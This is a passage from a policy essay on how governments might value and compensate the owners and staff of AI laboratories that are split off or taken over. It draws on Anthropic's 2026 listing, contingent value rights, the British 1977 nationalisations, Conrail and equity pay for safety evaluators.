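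For most profitable companies, the accountants multiplied yearly profit by a number taken from similar listed companies. If Company A's laboratory earned $10 billion and similar companies traded at 40 times their profit, the laboratory would be worth $400 billion. But moving $3 billion of shared data centre costs from the laboratory to the cloud business would add $120 billion to the estimate. The method also fails when a company has no profit. Anthropic, for example, lost $104 billion in nine months, much of it from a one-off charge (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

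When a company made up most of a listed group, the accountants started with the group's market value and subtracted the value of its other businesses. Company A's other two businesses are worth $1.6 trillion, so a 5% error in valuing them would change the $400 billion estimate for the laboratory by $80 billion, or 20%.

The accountants valued some loss-making companies by what their assets would sell for. This method works fairly well for a shipyard but less well for an AI laboratory. The laboratory's chips might sell for $30 billion, but most of its value lies in its models and in researchers who can leave.

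A valuer can also assign probabilities to possible futures, as in the Company B example. There, changing the probability of success by 0.1 changes the result by $93 billion, and AI experts disagree about such probabilities by much more than 0.1.

### What a market added at Anthropic

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In November, the company offered shares to the public at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares ended the first day at just over $97, Stan reported, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

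Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a May share price of $589.01, which is not comparable with $83. The valuations imply about 1.6 billion shares in May and 18 billion in November, so Anthropic must have split each share into several.

Experts' disagreement about Anthropic's value did not end once its shares had a market price. In October the research firm New Constructs had said that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its valuation at the offer price. But an investor who bought in the offering and then came to share that view could sell within hours, and a court could use the market price without choosing between experts.

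It would still need to decide which price to use, because the offer and the opening trade were more than $500 billion apart. Averaging prices over several months would reduce this problem but would not remove the effect of politics. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and investors may already be paying less for Anthropic because they fear a law like the one Sanders proposed.

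The full rise in Anthropic's valuation, from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion in November, can't be treated as the cost of having no market, because part of it was new money. By Anthropic's account, that money came to about $118 billion, of which $91.6 billion came from the public offering and the rest from the private sale alongside it. Without it, the company was worth roughly $1.38 trillion, 43% more than in May.

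Anthropic's revenue had grown by about as much as its valuation. Fortune (2026) reported that its sales in May were running at a yearly rate of $47 billion. Its revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year and equivalent to $68 billion a year. Investors therefore paid about 20 times yearly revenue on both occasions. The two revenue figures are not quite the same measure, but revenue growth alone could explain the whole increase in valuation.

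Investors also knew more in November than in May. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, with results up to September, according to SmartAsset. Before that, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) had to infer the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers), which it put at about 44%. It calculated that a margin below 35% would cut its estimate of Anthropic's value by at least 70%. The May investors also expected a listing within months, so they had little reason to demand a large discount for shares they couldn't yet sell.

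The private sale in November allows a better comparison because it took place at the same time as the public offering. The buyers paid the offering price of $83 a share, although they could not immediately resell their shares to the public. That suggests no discount for the resale restriction, but the buyers were cloud and chip companies that also do business with Anthropic and may have had other reasons to invest.

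### The price of being unable to sell

Economists have made similar comparisons for many listed companies that sold some shares privately. The private buyers had to wait before reselling, while the company's other shares traded freely. William Silber (1991) studied 69 such sales from the 1980s, when the wait was generally two years, and found an average discount of about 34%.

Some of that discount probably had nothing to do with the wait, since private buyers may also want a lower price for the trouble of investigating a risky company. Mukesh Bajaj and colleagues (2001) compared private sales of shares that buyers could resell freely with sales of shares they could not. After allowing for other differences, they attributed a discount of only about 7% to the restriction.

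Other studies compare a company's private share sales with its later listing price and often find discounts above 40%. They have the same weakness as the Anthropic comparison, because companies tend to list after doing well.

These studies covered shares that would become saleable on a known date. If a law barred Company A's laboratory from ever listing, its shareholders might wait much longer to sell. Suppose they therefore value their $400 billion of laboratory shares 25% lower. The shares would be worth $300 billion to them, a loss of $100 billion, or $10 for every Company A share. A 7% discount would cost them $28 billion, and a 34% discount $136 billion.

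When shareholders cannot easily sell their shares, the value they lose does not go to anyone else. A pension fund that planned to keep the shares for 20 years would lose less than a shareholder who needs cash next month, so regular private auctions where the second could sell to the first might recover part of the loss without creating a daily share price.

The discount also matters if a government pays owners in unlisted shares. To give them $400 billion in value at a 25% discount, it would have to hand over shares that would be worth $533 billion if listed. A government that buys a whole company for cash has less reason to apply a discount, because the buyer can usually decide to list the company.

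### Cash, bonds, shares and promises

Suppose a government takes over Company B, puts the company's chance of success at 0.4, and offers the owners $392 billion in cash. The owners put the chance at 0.6, which makes the company worth $578 billion to them, so they think the offer is $186 billion too low and go to court. If the government wins the case, taxpayers gain $558 billion if Company B succeeds and lose $372 billion if it fails.

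Paying owners in bonds spreads the cost over time but does not settle this disagreement, and it adds another about the interest rate. If the government paid with ten-year bonds at 3% when similar bonds paid 5%, bonds with a face value of $392 billion would be worth about $331 billion on the first day.

If owners keep unlisted shares in a separated company, they and the government need not agree on its chance of success, because the owners gain if it does well and lose if it does badly. This suits a spin-off better than a takeover, where the government may not want the old owners to keep any of the company.

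Buyers and sellers who disagree about the future can also use a contingent value right, which is a promise to pay more later if a stated event happens. Buyers first used these rights in the late 1980s to guarantee the value of shares they paid with, and later mainly to settle disagreements about uncertain events, according to a note from PLI, which trains lawyers. They are common when one drug company buys another before regulators have approved a new drug. About 29% of takeovers in the life sciences used them in the year to April 2023, up from 10% between 2013 and 2017, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Key Components and Trends of CVRs in Life Sciences Public M&A Deals* (2023).

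For Company B, the government could pay $20 billion immediately and another $930 billion if the company succeeds. The government puts the chance of success at 40%, so it estimates that the package costs $392 billion ($20 billion plus 0.4 times $930 billion). The owners put the chance at 60%, so they estimate that it is worth $578 billion. Both sides think the price is fair, even though they disagree about the company's prospects. The preferred shareholders would receive the immediate $20 billion and another $75 billion on success, and the ordinary shareholders would receive the remaining $855 billion.

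The drawback is the incentive the package gives the owners. Suppose Company B could follow a safer plan of releasing models more slowly, which would make it worth $500 billion for certain.

| Payment to owners | Risky plan succeeds | Risky plan fails | Safer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or a fixed bond | $392 billion | $392 billion | $392 billion |
| Unlisted shares, before any discount | $950 billion | $20 billion | $500 billion |
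| $20 billion now, $930 billion on success | $950 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Owners with cash or a bond have no financial reason to prefer either plan. Owners with shares would prefer the safer plan if they thought the risky one had a 40% chance of success, and the risky plan if they thought the chance was 60%. Owners with the contingent right would prefer the risky plan even if its chance of success were 1%, because the safer plan never triggers the second payment.

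These preferences matter only if the former owners can still influence the laboratory. An investment fund that has sold its shares may have no influence left, but founders and senior researchers may hold the same right while still deciding whether the next model is ready for release.

A deadline can make the problem worse. When the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought its rival Celgene, it promised Celgene's shareholders up to $9 more a share, or $6.4 billion in total, if regulators approved three drugs in time. One approval came about five weeks late, so the company owed them nothing. The holders accused it of delaying deliberately and lost in court, according to Murr, Glover and Berns (2024), in *Behind The 'CVR Spin' Method Of Unlocking Assets In M&A*. If $930 billion depended on a release date, Company B's former owners would have a strong reason to hurry and the government would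 have an equally strong reason to delay, so even a well-founded safety delay would look suspicious.

The government could extend the deadline whenever a regulator orders a delay, and make payment conditional on the model passing safety tests. It could also pay in steps as the company's value rises, so that the owners would receive something if the company were worth $500 billion. The right would then resemble a share, and the two sides would again have to agree on how to measure the company's value.

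### When a payment right counts as a security

If a contingent right counts as a security, the issuer normally has to register it with the SEC, as with new shares. SEC staff have said since the 1980s that they would not object to unregistered rights in a merger under certain conditions. Murr and colleagues list five:

- The right is an integral part of the price in the merger.
- It carries no votes, dividends or stated interest.
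- The holder cannot transfer it, except by operation of law, for example through inheritance.
- No certificate represents it.
- The payment does not depend on the company's operating results.

The ban on transfers matters most. Sidley's *2024 Survey of Trends and Key Components of CVRs* (2024) reports that only one of the contingent rights in life-sciences deals since 2019 was transferable. Banning transfers to avoid registration makes the right harder to value and impossible to sell.

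The staff have not always insisted on the condition about operating results. In a letter to the SEC, the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the staff have accepted payments linked to revenue from particular products. A right that paid out when one named model reached a sales target might therefore be acceptable, but one linked to Company B's total profit probably would not. The staff were considering mergers, not legally required separations, so a statute should state how it treats such rights.

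These conditions would matter if Company A or a private buyer had to make the later payment, but not if the US government did, because securities that the government issues or guarantees are exempt from registration.

Murr and colleagues also describe a way to separate a business before registering its shares. The parent puts the shares into a trust and gives its own shareholders non-transferable rights to any income or sale proceeds from them. The business can register and distribute the shares later. Company A could separate its laboratory faster this way than through an ordinary spin-off, which can take six months even if the businesses are easy to divide.

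For Company A, however, the tax could be enormous, because its gain on the laboratory is $360 billion. The method suits small drug companies that have past losses to set against the gain. Company A's shareholders would also own a claim on one of the world's most important AI laboratories, but they would have no votes, no published accounts and no way to sell the claim.

### Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding companies

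Britain's Labour Party won office in February 1974 after promising to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. It announced the compensation terms in March 1975. After two failed bills, the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act became law in March 1977, and the state took ownership of 31 companies that year.

The Act based compensation on share prices between September 1973 and February 1974, before the election could affect them. For an unlisted company, this meant estimating what its shares would have sold for on the stock exchange during those six months. A representative of each company's shareholders negotiated with the government, and either side could go to a special tribunal if they failed to agree.

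The formula left out everything that happened to the companies in the three years before the takeover, including inflation. It also left out any control premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a whole company. According to the owners, that premium averaged 34% in successful takeover bids in early 1977.

The owners of seven businesses took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

| Company | Government accountants' first estimate | Owners' valuation at takeover | Payment |
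|---|---|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation | £31–35 million | At least £275 million, before a control premium | £95 million |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £4.2–4.6 million | £37.7 million | £5.3 million |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £11.5–12.7 million | £25 million | £14.45 million |
| Kincaid | £3.0–3.3 million | £18 million | £3.8 million |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £2.8–3.2 million | £16 million | £6 million |
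| Brooke Marine | £0.9–1.0 million | £5 million | £1.8 million |
| Hall Russell | £0.9–1.0 million | £3.5 million | £1.5 million |

British Aircraft Corporation's yearly profit before tax rose from £6.6 million in 1972 to £39.9 million in 1976. The government first wanted to base the price on 1972 profits and later accepted those of 1973. Its offer rose from £51 million to £95 million during nearly two years of talks. Both figures were net of a £19.7 million deduction for dividends the company had paid after February 1974.

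That deduction came from rules meant to stop owners from taking assets out of the companies before the takeover. The Act limited dividends and let the state recover losses from unusual transactions. An AI statute would need similar rules that apply from the day it is announced, since a laboratory could license its model weights to another company with the same owners in an afternoon.

The owners received government bonds that they could sell, paying about 10% or 11% a year, with interest from the day of the takeover. The government made its first payments in 1978, before the two sides had agreed on a total, but most of the final payments came only in 1980. The bonds paid a little less than the Bank of England's minimum lending rate, which averaged 12.1% over the period.

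In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the owners on every point. It held that compensation must normally be reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform may justify paying less than full market value. It would overrule a national parliament only if the parliament's judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The judges accepted the old share prices because any later price might have reflected the nationalisation. They noted that the formula would have protected owners if their companies had declined. They rejected the control premium because the state was taking the companies by compulsion, not making a takeover bid.

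The point about decline is weaker than it sounds, because the government dropped one shipbuilder, Drypool, from the bill after the company became insolvent, and so avoided at least one bad purchase. The Conservative government that took office in 1979 called the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies, but kept them because many people had already sold their shares on the basis of the announced terms.

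The ruling would not help the US government much, because the Fifth Amendment generally requires the value at the time of the taking. The same formula would also be far harsher for an AI company. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in all of 2024 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so share prices from three years earlier would leave out almost the entire business. A fairer formula could use prices from just before the announcement and adjust them for how other technology shares moved afterwards. In Britain, a link to the main index of industrial shares would have added about 31% for the aircraft companies and 40% for the shipbuilders.

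### Conrail's certificates of value

Several railways in the north-eastern United States went bankrupt around 1970, including the largest, Penn Central. In 1973 Congress decided to combine their useful lines in a new company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail. The old railways would receive Conrail shares as payment. The Supreme Court upheld this plan in 1974 because the railways could sue the government for any shortfall.

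Congress added certificates of value in 1976 to cover the shortfall in advance. A special court would decide what the railways' property would have been worth in a liquidation. The certificates would pay that amount plus 8% interest a year, minus the value of the Conrail shares and any dividends. The government guaranteed payment by the end of 1987, under *45 USC 746*.

Suppose a railway handed over property worth $100 in April 1976. With five years of interest, the railway would be entitled to $147. If its Conrail shares were worth $60 by then, the certificate would pay $87. If the shares were worthless, it would pay the full $147.

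The law also valued the Conrail shares at their average price over 120 trading days or, if they did not trade, at a price set by majority vote of three experts. The government's rail agency would choose one expert, the directors elected by the shareholders would choose another, and those two experts would choose the third. An AI statute could copy this arrangement for a laboratory whose shares never trade publicly.

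The railways transferred their property on April 1, 1976. Conrail kept losing money and its shares became worthless, so the certificates had to cover the whole price. The government valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while Penn Central asked for about $12 billion. By November 1980 the case was costing the government $20 million a year, and officials did not expect a decision until the mid-1980s, according to *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), an Office of Management and Budget briefing for President Jimmy Carter.

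Market interest rates had also risen well above the certificates' 8%, so an investor would have paid much less than face value for a certificate due in 1987. Officials feared that the certificates would no longer provide the compensation the Constitution required, even if the court valued the property correctly. They preferred to pay cash immediately because raising the certificates' rate would need a vote in Congress.

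According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*, three days after the briefing the two sides announced a settlement that valued the property at $1.46 billion. With interest, the payment came to about $2.1 billion. The settlement plan also required Penn Central to hand over its Conrail shares, so the government could reorganise the railway again without another dispute over the shares' value.

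Congress later found that the reorganisation had cost taxpayers "many billions of dollars over original estimates" (GPO). Conrail recovered after further reforms in 1981, and the government sold it to the public in 1987.

Unlike ordinary shares, the certificates protected the old owners if the new company failed. At an AI laboratory, that guarantee could be expensive and encourage risk-taking. Suppose Company B's owners kept their shares and received certificates that guaranteed them $392 billion. If the company succeeded, their shares would be worth $950 billion. If it failed, their shares would be worth $20 billion and the government would pay them another $372 billion. The package would be worth $615 billion on average, far more than the company. The owners would also prefer the risky plan to the safer one, which would give them only $500 billion. The government could prevent both problems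 by claiming everything above $392 billion, but the shares and certificates together would then be close to a bond.

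## Staff pay outside public markets

Researchers who own shares in an AI laboratory also build and test its models, so what they own and when they can sell it may affect safety more directly than any compensation a government pays to outside investors.

OpenAI expected to spend about $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though the earliest employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

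### Options, restricted shares and profit units

An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Start-ups often give options to their early employees. Suppose an engineer at Company B has 10,000 vested options at $20 and the shares are now worth $100. Buying the shares costs $200,000. The engineer may also owe income tax on the $800,000 gain, which is $320,000 at a 40% rate. At a listed company, the engineer could sell some shares the same day to cover both bills. At Company B, the engineer needs $520,000 in cash to obtain shares that the company may not let them resell. People who resign often have only 90 days to find the money before their options lapse.

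Later employees usually receive restricted share units, which are promises of shares after a set period of work. The employee pays nothing for the shares but owes income tax on receiving them. To spare staff a tax bill they cannot pay, unlisted companies often add a second condition, such as a listing or a sale of the company. Employees who complete the work period receive no shares until that condition is also met.

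For several years OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units, which entitled them to part of its future profits up to a cap. Ordinary shares replaced the units when the company reorganised in October 2025.

Start-up equity grants usually vest over four years, with nothing vesting in the first 12 months. For decades, start-ups have used this waiting period, called a cliff, to keep new employees from leaving, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. If a $2 million grant vests monthly over four years, a researcher who leaves after five months now keeps about $208,000 instead of nothing.

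The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted new employees to take more risks in their work without worrying about losing their jobs before any shares vested. Walker thinks OpenAI was also more worried about losing researchers to rivals than about early departures. The change also means a new safety researcher would lose less money by resigning in protest, although that was not its stated purpose.

### Who decides when staff may sell

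Unlisted companies cannot always enforce their limits on share sales. Before its listing, Anthropic refused to let special-purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy one company's shares, acquire its stock, but many claimed to hold it anyway. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that some had signed side contracts with authorised shareholders, which a company can hardly detect. Under Delaware law, restrictions that a company adds after people have acquired their shares also bind only the holders who agree to them. A law that kept a laboratory's shares off the market would have to deal with the same side contracts.

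Most staff wait for a tender offer, in which a buyer offers one price for employees' shares during a short period. OpenAI's staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion. They sold about $7 billion more in the summer of 2026, at a price valuing the company at $852 billion. Investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in earlier sales, but OpenAI itself bought them in the 2026 sale, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

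Staff who sold OpenAI shares in the summer received a price set in a March funding round. Within months, investors were paying a price that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so the staff had received about two thirds as much per share. The new investors may have bought shares with stronger rights, and nobody could be sure that the price would rise. But when a company buys its own shares, a low price benefits the owners who do not sell, and they may include the managers who chose the terms.

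Some employees prefer to wait for a public listing before selling their shares. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5–6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff in early 2026, but the staff sold less than that, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing. The price was better, at least at first. But Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that employees of the chip maker Cerebras who kept their shares did badly because the price fell sharply in the six months after its listing.

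Not everyone can sell their shares as soon as a company lists. Existing shareholders normally sign lock-up agreements, promising to keep their shares for a time so that many sales at once do not push down the price. Anthropic's agreements release the shares in stages.

| Date | Shares that holders may sell | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
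| December 15 | Up to 303 million | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million | The same |
| January 19 | Up to 353 million | The same |
| February 2 | Up to 353 million | The same |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion | The same |

The figures come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further share releases follow later results. On the first day, the staff group could sell at most 10% of its locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That 10% was worth about $26 billion at the $83 offer price. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but the trading figures don't show how many came from staff.

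Anthropic also considered making ordinary employees sell shares through preset trading plans, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Employees using such a plan set the timing, amount and price of their sales in advance. Reuters reported in July that usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use these plans. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the idea.

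### How unlisted pay changes behaviour

When a company's shares have no daily price, its researchers don't see them lose value the morning after a colleague's warning or a delayed release. That may make patient work easier. But the price then changes in large jumps, at funding rounds and tender offers, which gives staff a reason to want an impressive model finished before each one.

Unlisted shares also tie an employee's savings to a single company. Suppose a researcher at Company A's former laboratory has $4 million in its shares and little else, and a six-month safety delay would permanently reduce the laboratory's value by a quarter. A researcher who recommended the delay would stand to lose $1 million. A serious accident could make the shares worthless, which is a reason for care, but that loss would be the same whether the accident harmed a thousand people or a million.

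An employee who could sell some shares and diversify would have less to lose from either event. At an unlisted company, managers decide whether employees can sell. An employee who expects a tender offer next spring has a reason not to annoy the managers before then, even if nobody has made a threat.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing profit units that had already vested.

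Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left that spring without signing. He expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. A few days later Vox published company documents with his signature that let OpenAI cancel vested units or exclude their owners from tender offers. The company had also given some departing employees only a week to sign.

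Later that month OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In June, CNBC reported that former employees had been subject to lower selling limits than current ones. OpenAI said it would treat the two groups alike.

A company's power to exclude someone from a sale may matter more than its power to cancel their units. Cancellation is easy to recognise and to challenge in court. But a company can usually find an ordinary business reason to leave someone out of a tender offer, and that person may have no other way to sell.

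OpenAI apparently never carried out its threat to cancel units, so the number of cancellations does not measure the threat's effect. No one can count the people who signed and kept quiet, because the agreement forbade them to talk about it. A statute could void such clauses and require companies to offer current and former staff the same terms in every tender offer. US securities rules already forbid companies, including unlisted ones, to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, but those rules would often not cover a report that a model might help someone make a weapon.

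### What listing changes

After the lock-up ends, employees of a listed company no longer need a tender offer to sell their shares. They must still obey insider-trading rules, but they can leave, criticise their former employer and sell their shares on the open market. Some will give the money away. Anthropic matches some of its employees' charitable gifts, and Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost to shareholders was visible in the figures the company showed investors before the listing. An employee who has irrevocably given half of their shares to charity personally loses half as much from a safety delay, though the charity loses the other half.

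Departures may weaken a company's research. Shai Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied 1,488 American companies that listed between 1985 and 2003 and 323 that filed to list but withdrew. Struggling companies may be more likely to withdraw, which would bias a simple comparison, so Bernstein used Nasdaq movements during the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, but should otherwise have little effect on the quality of its research years later.

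He found that listing reduced the average number of citations to a company's patents by about 40%, while the number of patents hardly changed. Inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying patents from others.

These companies were mostly far smaller than Anthropic, and patent citations are weak evidence of a language model's quality. The finding about departures is more relevant, because it probably depends on staff being able to sell their shares. But the effect may be weaker at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employees had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Many employees who wanted to sell and leave could already have done so. The study also does not show whether the people who leave are the most cautious or the most ambitious.

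A listing brings more disclosure. Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter and describe the main risks to its business. Federal law also protects employees of companies that report to the SEC from retaliation for reporting fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include false statements about safety testing. If Company A spun off its laboratory, the laboratory's staff would have this protection even without a listing, because the laboratory would have to register its shares.

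Quarterly results can also encourage executives to focus on the next few months. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, 2017) tested this using the number of a chief executive's shares and options due to vest in each quarter. That number depends on grants made several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities. In quarters when more was due to vest, spending on research, development and equipment grew more slowly.

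An earlier version of the study, from 2013, compared chief executives at the 25th percentile for vesting shares with those at the 75th. Research spending grew less at the second group's companies. The difference was 0.11% of total assets, or $11 million for a company with $10 billion in assets, which was 37% of the average growth in research spending.

Investors often welcome spending on AI chips, so the chief executive of a laboratory might gain nothing by cutting it. Cutting safety testing would be more tempting, because investors rarely see how much of it a company does, but the study did not examine safety spending. Most employees do not control a budget, though they do control how hard they work to finish a model on time. Anthropic's largest share release comes just after its annual results, which gives thousands of people a reason to want good news that week. Preset plans that spread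 sales over many dates would make any one week matter less.

### Cash for people who judge risk

A laboratory could pay cash instead of shares to the people who test models for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release them. The researcher with $4 million in shares would then not lose $1 million by recommending a delay. If 200 people at Company A's former laboratory each received $1 million a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $200 million a year, or 0.4% of its revenue. Paying every employee in cash would cost far more, and an unprofitable laboratory would have to raise the money from investors.

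Other industries have similar rules. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. In the EU, banks must pay risk and compliance staff independently of the results of the businesses those staff supervise.

Some people object that a personal stake makes a warning more believable. If colleagues know that a delay will cost an evaluator $1 million, they can tell that the evaluator is serious. They may also listen more readily to someone who shares their financial stake than to a separate group of inspectors. For example, Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his wealth is one reason so many people paid attention to him.

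But few people would make that sacrifice, and an evaluator with a lot to lose may find reasons to believe that a worrying test result is harmless. Whether cash is better depends partly on how the laboratory makes decisions. If it sets in advance the test result that will stop a release, nobody has to guess whether the evaluator is sincere, and cash is clearly better. If managers decide each case by argument, the evaluator's credibility matters more. Even then, cash seems safer, since credibility only helps if the evaluator raises the alarm.

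A laboratory's board could adopt the rule tomorrow. A regulator could also require it of any company that relies on its own safety tests to obtain permission for a release. A reluctant company could:

- give the official title of evaluator to a few junior employees and leave the real decision with executives who own shares;
- pay a cash bonus that rises with the company's valuation;
- promise evaluators a later job in the product team, with a large grant of shares.

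A rule would therefore have to cover everyone who can approve or overrule a safety decision, and every payment linked to the company's value. It would also have to cover shares that people already own, because switching to a cash salary would hardly change the incentives of an Anthropic evaluator with $44 million in shares. When US officials must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest, the government lets them postpone the tax on their gains, and Congress could offer evaluators the same terms. Evaluators at an unlisted laboratory would also need a buyer for their shares.

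### Caps on returns

OpenAI's original structure limited what investors and staff could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. One apparent aim was to make owners less likely to put profit before the public interest. Weiss doubts that such caps work.

He argues that some important investors care more about other benefits than about the capped profit. A large technology company may invest in a laboratory to get early access to its models or to learn about possible partners. A cloud company that has reached its cap could still make billions through a separate contract to sell computing power to the laboratory.

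Caps also make owners more cautious about financial risk, which may lead them to oppose spending on safety. Suppose an employee's shares will be worth $3 million if Company B releases a model now, or either $2 million or $8 million, with equal probability, if it spends another year on safety. The delay would bring an average of $5 million, so the employee would favour it. With a cap of $3 million, the delay would bring either $2 million or $3 million, an average of $2.5 million, and the employee would prefer to release the model now.

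In other cases a cap has the intended effect. Suppose a reckless plan has a 40% chance of making the shares worth $10 million and otherwise makes them worthless, while a careful plan makes them worth $3 million for certain. A $3 million cap reduces the average value of the reckless plan from $4 million to $1.2 million and leaves the careful plan's value unchanged. But a cap discourages gambles of every kind, sometimes including safety work.

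A laboratory's founders can write caps into its charter, as OpenAI's did. Congress could make caps a condition of federal contracts, and a state attorney general could ask for them when a charity reorganises a laboratory. Imposing caps on shares people already own would invite a claim for compensation. A company could get around a cap on what staff earn from shares by raising salaries, or by granting new shares each year so that the limit starts again from a higher price. Researchers could also move to a laboratory without caps. Weiss thinks the difficulty of attracting talent and capital could outweigh the benefits of caps for most AI start-ups. OpenAI gave up its caps in 2025.

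### Deferring and recovering pay

A dangerous fault in a model may be discovered long after the people who approved it have received their bonuses. Banks had the same problem with bad loans. After the 2008 financial crisis, international guidelines recommended that banks hold back 40–60% of senior employees' bonuses for at least three years and cancel some of the money if the business later did badly. Britain introduced delays of up to seven years for the most senior managers and a power to recover bonuses for up to ten. In 2025 it cut the delay to four years, partly to make London more attractive to banks.

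*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with other companies before and after Britain introduced its pay code. The risk posed to the financial system fell more at the British banks than at the other companies, but the banks' chief executives also became more likely to leave. Regulators were changing many other bank rules in the same years, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop in risk to the pay code.

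A laboratory experiment that the Bank of England published in 2018 assigned people to different pay schemes. Participants took fewer risks if they could lose a bonus later, but the effect weakened when they had to reach a demanding target to earn the bonus. An AI company that deferred its bonuses but paid them only for meeting a release date might therefore see little reduction in risk-taking.

Companies can cancel pay they still owe much more easily than they can recover pay they have already handed over. In 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo punished two former executives over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. It cancelled $47 million of one executive's unexercised stock options, but had to demand $28 million back from the other.

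Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have needed a policy to recover executives' performance pay if the company corrects serious errors in its accounts. Anthropic now has to comply. But the rule is not triggered by an accident caused by a model, does not cover shares that vest only with time, and does not apply to unlisted laboratories. Congress could add a trigger for hiding a dangerous test result and extend the rule to unlisted developers. Banking regulators may be slow to carry out such instructions, though. Congress told them in 2010 to write rules on bankers' bonuses, and they were still proposing new drafts in 2024.

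Banks found ways around the pay rules. When the EU limited bonuses in 2014, many raised salaries or paid monthly allowances, which they could not cancel after a bad result. Banks also compensated people they hired from competitors for the deferred bonuses they gave up. British regulators responded in 2017 by letting a former employer's decision to cancel a bonus apply to the compensation paid by the new bank. AI companies could also compensate new hires for lost deferred pay, and a researcher who caused a serious accident might move to a rival before anyone discovered it.

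Deferral could also recreate the problem with OpenAI's exit agreements. If a company holds five years of a researcher's pay and can cancel it for "misconduct", the researcher has good reason not to criticise the company. An independent panel should therefore decide on cancellations, using a short list of reasons that excludes public criticism. The deferred pay should be in cash or government bonds, because unlisted shares would tie even more of the researcher's money to the company's next release.

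### Staff in a forced separation

Suppose a researcher in Company A's laboratory has 3,000 unvested Company A shares, worth $600,000, when the laboratory becomes a separate company. If Company A treated the researcher like any other shareholder, the researcher would keep the 3,000 shares, now worth $160 each, and receive 300 laboratory shares worth $400 each. The total would still be $600,000, but four fifths of it would depend on the former parent's share price. If Company A still sold computing power to the laboratory, the laboratory's staff would profit through their Company A shares when the laboratory paid too much.

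The alternative is to replace the whole grant with 1,500 laboratory shares. That ends the tie to Company A but leaves the researcher with only unlisted shares. If the researcher valued them 25% lower because they were hard to sell, the laboratory would have to offer 2,000 shares to compensate. The number also depends on the laboratory's estimated value. At $300 billion, the researcher would be due 2,000 shares even without a discount, and at $600 billion only 1,000.

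A spin-off does not normally make unvested shares vest early. A sale to another company sometimes does, especially if the new owner dismisses the employee. Early vesting protects staff pay, but it also lets everyone leave at once without losing that pay.

If the government bought a laboratory outright, it would have to pay for vested shares. Staff might have a much weaker claim for unvested ones, which are only a promise of shares in return for future work. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had a contract to buy steel cheaply, after the government took over the steelmaker's production and made the contract useless. A statute should therefore specify what happens to unvested shares, and could turn them into cash payments on the original vesting dates.

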